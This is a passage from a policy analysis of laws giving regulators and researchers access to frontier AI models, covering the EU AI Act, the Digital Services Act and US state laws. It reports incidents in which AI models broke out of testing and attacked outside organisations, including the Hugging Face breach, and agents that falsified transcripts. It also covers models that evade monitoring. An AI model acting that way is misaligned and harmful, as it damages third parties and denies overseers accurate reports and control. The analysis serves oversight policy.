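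The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which keeps the test questions secret. Those logs could also help catch a thief, and the regulation lets the Commission have them disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The check on recent contracts could be awkward for METR and Apollo Research, which know frontier companies well partly because they have recently worked with them.

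### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026 the AI Office used its new powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

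The scientific panel contributed questions. The companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November, describes this work without mentioning a qualified alert. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

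On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. A formal investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. But the Commission does not have to open one before asking for access, because the July regulation already allows it to request information and evaluate models.

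The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during internal tests, so the companies may argue that it does not apply. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed whether the Act reached this far. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased prototype. If the exemption covers such models, the Commission cannot use its strongest power on the systems that outsiders know least about.

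The AI Office could ask questions without an incident, but it first asked them after two very public incidents. It had held its powers for only about two months by then, so the timing is weak evidence of whether it will inspect a developer with a clean record.

### The code of practice

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

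The safety chapter requires a company assessing a model with systemic risk to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to doing its own testing. The model's release triggers this requirement, so nobody has to suspect a fault. Evaluation teams should get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

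A company may skip outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early and found no one qualified. The first exception is reasonable for a minor update, but the company itself makes the comparison, and a model that behaves well only in tests could pass as similar to a safe one. The second exception becomes harder to justify as more organisations learn to do this work.

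The code also applies after release, when companies should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, to chains of thought and to versions with few safeguards. Companies promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbor that researchers asked for in 2024. But each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so researchers it rejects get neither the access nor the protection.

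### What platform researchers can ask for

The AI Act gives its powers to officials, so a university researcher has no right under Articles 90 to 92 to see OpenAI's training logs. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), does give researchers rights over data from very large online platforms and search engines.

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers apply for a platform's non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. They must also show that the data is necessary for their research, but they do not have to show that the platform has done anything wrong.

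But researchers do have to specify the data they want, which could bring back the circularity problem. Rules that took effect in October 2025 address this by requiring platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, with example datasets and suggested ways to access them. A similar list for an AI company might name its internal tests, saved checkpoints and types of log. The company would write the list itself and could leave things out, but publishing a false list would be a clearer offence than disclosing nothing.

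A platform that objects to a data request has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend it. The platform can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to provide the data, or other data that would be sufficient. The regulator then decides. An AI developer under a similar rule could offer an on-site terminal instead of a download, but could not refuse without proposing an alternative.

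The early results are mixed. The clearest evidence concerns a simpler right in the same article, the right to access data that is already public on the platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. By then the DSA had applied to the largest platforms for more than two years, and a right of access helps researchers much less when enforcement takes that long.

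Tlaie and Farrell point out that the DSA also requires these platforms to undergo an outside audit every year and to give the auditors access to source code and all relevant data. They cite this requirement and the EU's external checks on high-risk medical devices as precedents for compulsory assessment of AI models.

### When must American companies report an incident?

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the main duties under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The most advanced developers must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports. They must also report critical safety incidents and share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, including risks from models they use only internally. But officials receive summaries written by the company and have no power to test a model or search the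 company's records. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases.

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

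Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the Hugging Face breach arguably did not qualify. The breach may have met one condition, because the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. But the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. An increase in catastrophic risk was also hard to establish, since there were no injuries and the financial loss was limited. A month later, the outside investigators reported falsified transcripts, which might count as deception, but they found these only after OpenAI had given them more data.

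The definition therefore requires information that an investigation would normally provide. This is less of a problem for developers than for assessors, because the developer has the duty to report and already holds the records. But a developer that doesn't read its transcripts closely may never learn that it has something to report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is surprising, reveals an advanced dangerous ability or exposes a failure of safety or security. The developer could send a short notice first and a full account later. The existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

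The AI Act has a similar weakness. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but many of its terms are vague. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required this but may not require it for future incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on "RubyGems", an incident discovered later, although the office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

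### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year will then need an independent audit every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law includes it.

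The audit recurs whether or not anyone suspects a problem. According to a guide by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the results. Officials who read them may learn enough to ask better questions without waiting for a leak or an accident.

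The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. This is useful because companies do break their promises, but a company could comply fully with a weak promise. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models internally. But if the company promises only to "consider" outside testing, the auditor can do little more than confirm that it did.

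The Illinois fines are small for companies of this size. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer with $10 billion in annual sales would risk up to $300 million under the EU's 3 per cent rule. For such a company, the publicity from breaking the Illinois law would probably matter more than the fine.

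### Voluntary access in Washington

The federal government has no comparable audit law. Several proposals are before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Access is tied to a model's release, so officials need no evidence of a fault to request it. But companies may decline, and the framework doesn't cover models they never release. It also gives independent assessors no access of their own.

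"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. The order says it imposes no licensing requirement, but in the same month the government used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders could not check what officials were asking for or how they used what they received.

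### What whistleblower protection adds

When officials need access to find the evidence that would justify it, an employee who already has access can tell them what to look for. Her report might give the EU's scientific panel the "reason to suspect" it needs, and the AI Office could ask for a particular record by name.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to silence them. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe", a much lower standard than proof, that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois adds stronger duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's general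 whistleblower rules now cover breaches of the AI Act.

The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 applies to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who notices something odd in the training records. The state's general whistleblower law may protect her, but mainly if she reports a breach of law. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Outside assessors such as METR are not on that list, so the law would not clearly protect an employee who took her concerns to one of them first.

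Whistleblower laws also depend on someone having seen the problem, which is less likely in a company with strict compartments.

### The case for compulsion, and the objections

Companies that object least to outside access are the most likely to grant it voluntarily. In METR's four-company review, for example, any participant could have quietly dropped out. Arnold and Llerena add that companies which volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those which don't. A legal duty would remove this disadvantage, because a developer's rivals would have to disclose the same things. It would also let assessors publish unwelcome findings with less worry about being invited back, provided that someone other than the developer chooses the next assessor.

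Cost is the weakest objection to requiring access from the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough assessment costs $1 million or more, and $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the Illinois law covers. Staff time would add to the cost. The same duty could be a real burden on small developers, which is a good reason for revenue thresholds.

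Secrecy is a harder problem, because if a government can demand model weights, spies have another place to look for them. Officials can reduce this risk by inspecting models on the developer's own computers, and the EU requires its appointed experts to have security protocols and keep business secrets confidential. The US government might also resist a European demand for an American company's weights. In September, it asked companies to withhold new models even from British testers.

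Strict confidentiality rules in some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about a company's internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena object that a warning is of little use if it stays in a state agency that lacks the authority or expertise to act on it. The public may therefore learn nothing from compulsory access unless the law also specifies what officials must publish.

The strongest objection to requiring access without evidence of harm is that public bodies have too little expertise to use it well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. If half of them worked in three teams of six, and each evaluation took four months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is meant to, the unit could complete nine a year. That might be enough to evaluate each leading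 developer once in depth, with little capacity left for incidents. An open letter summarised by Uuk complains that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

Tlaie and Farrell accept that the necessary infrastructure does not yet exist, but argue that waiting would let poor practices become the norm. They suggest starting with the most advanced models and the most serious uses. Illinois compromised by giving auditors about 18 months to prepare. Governments can also hire outside experts, as the July regulation allows the Commission to do.
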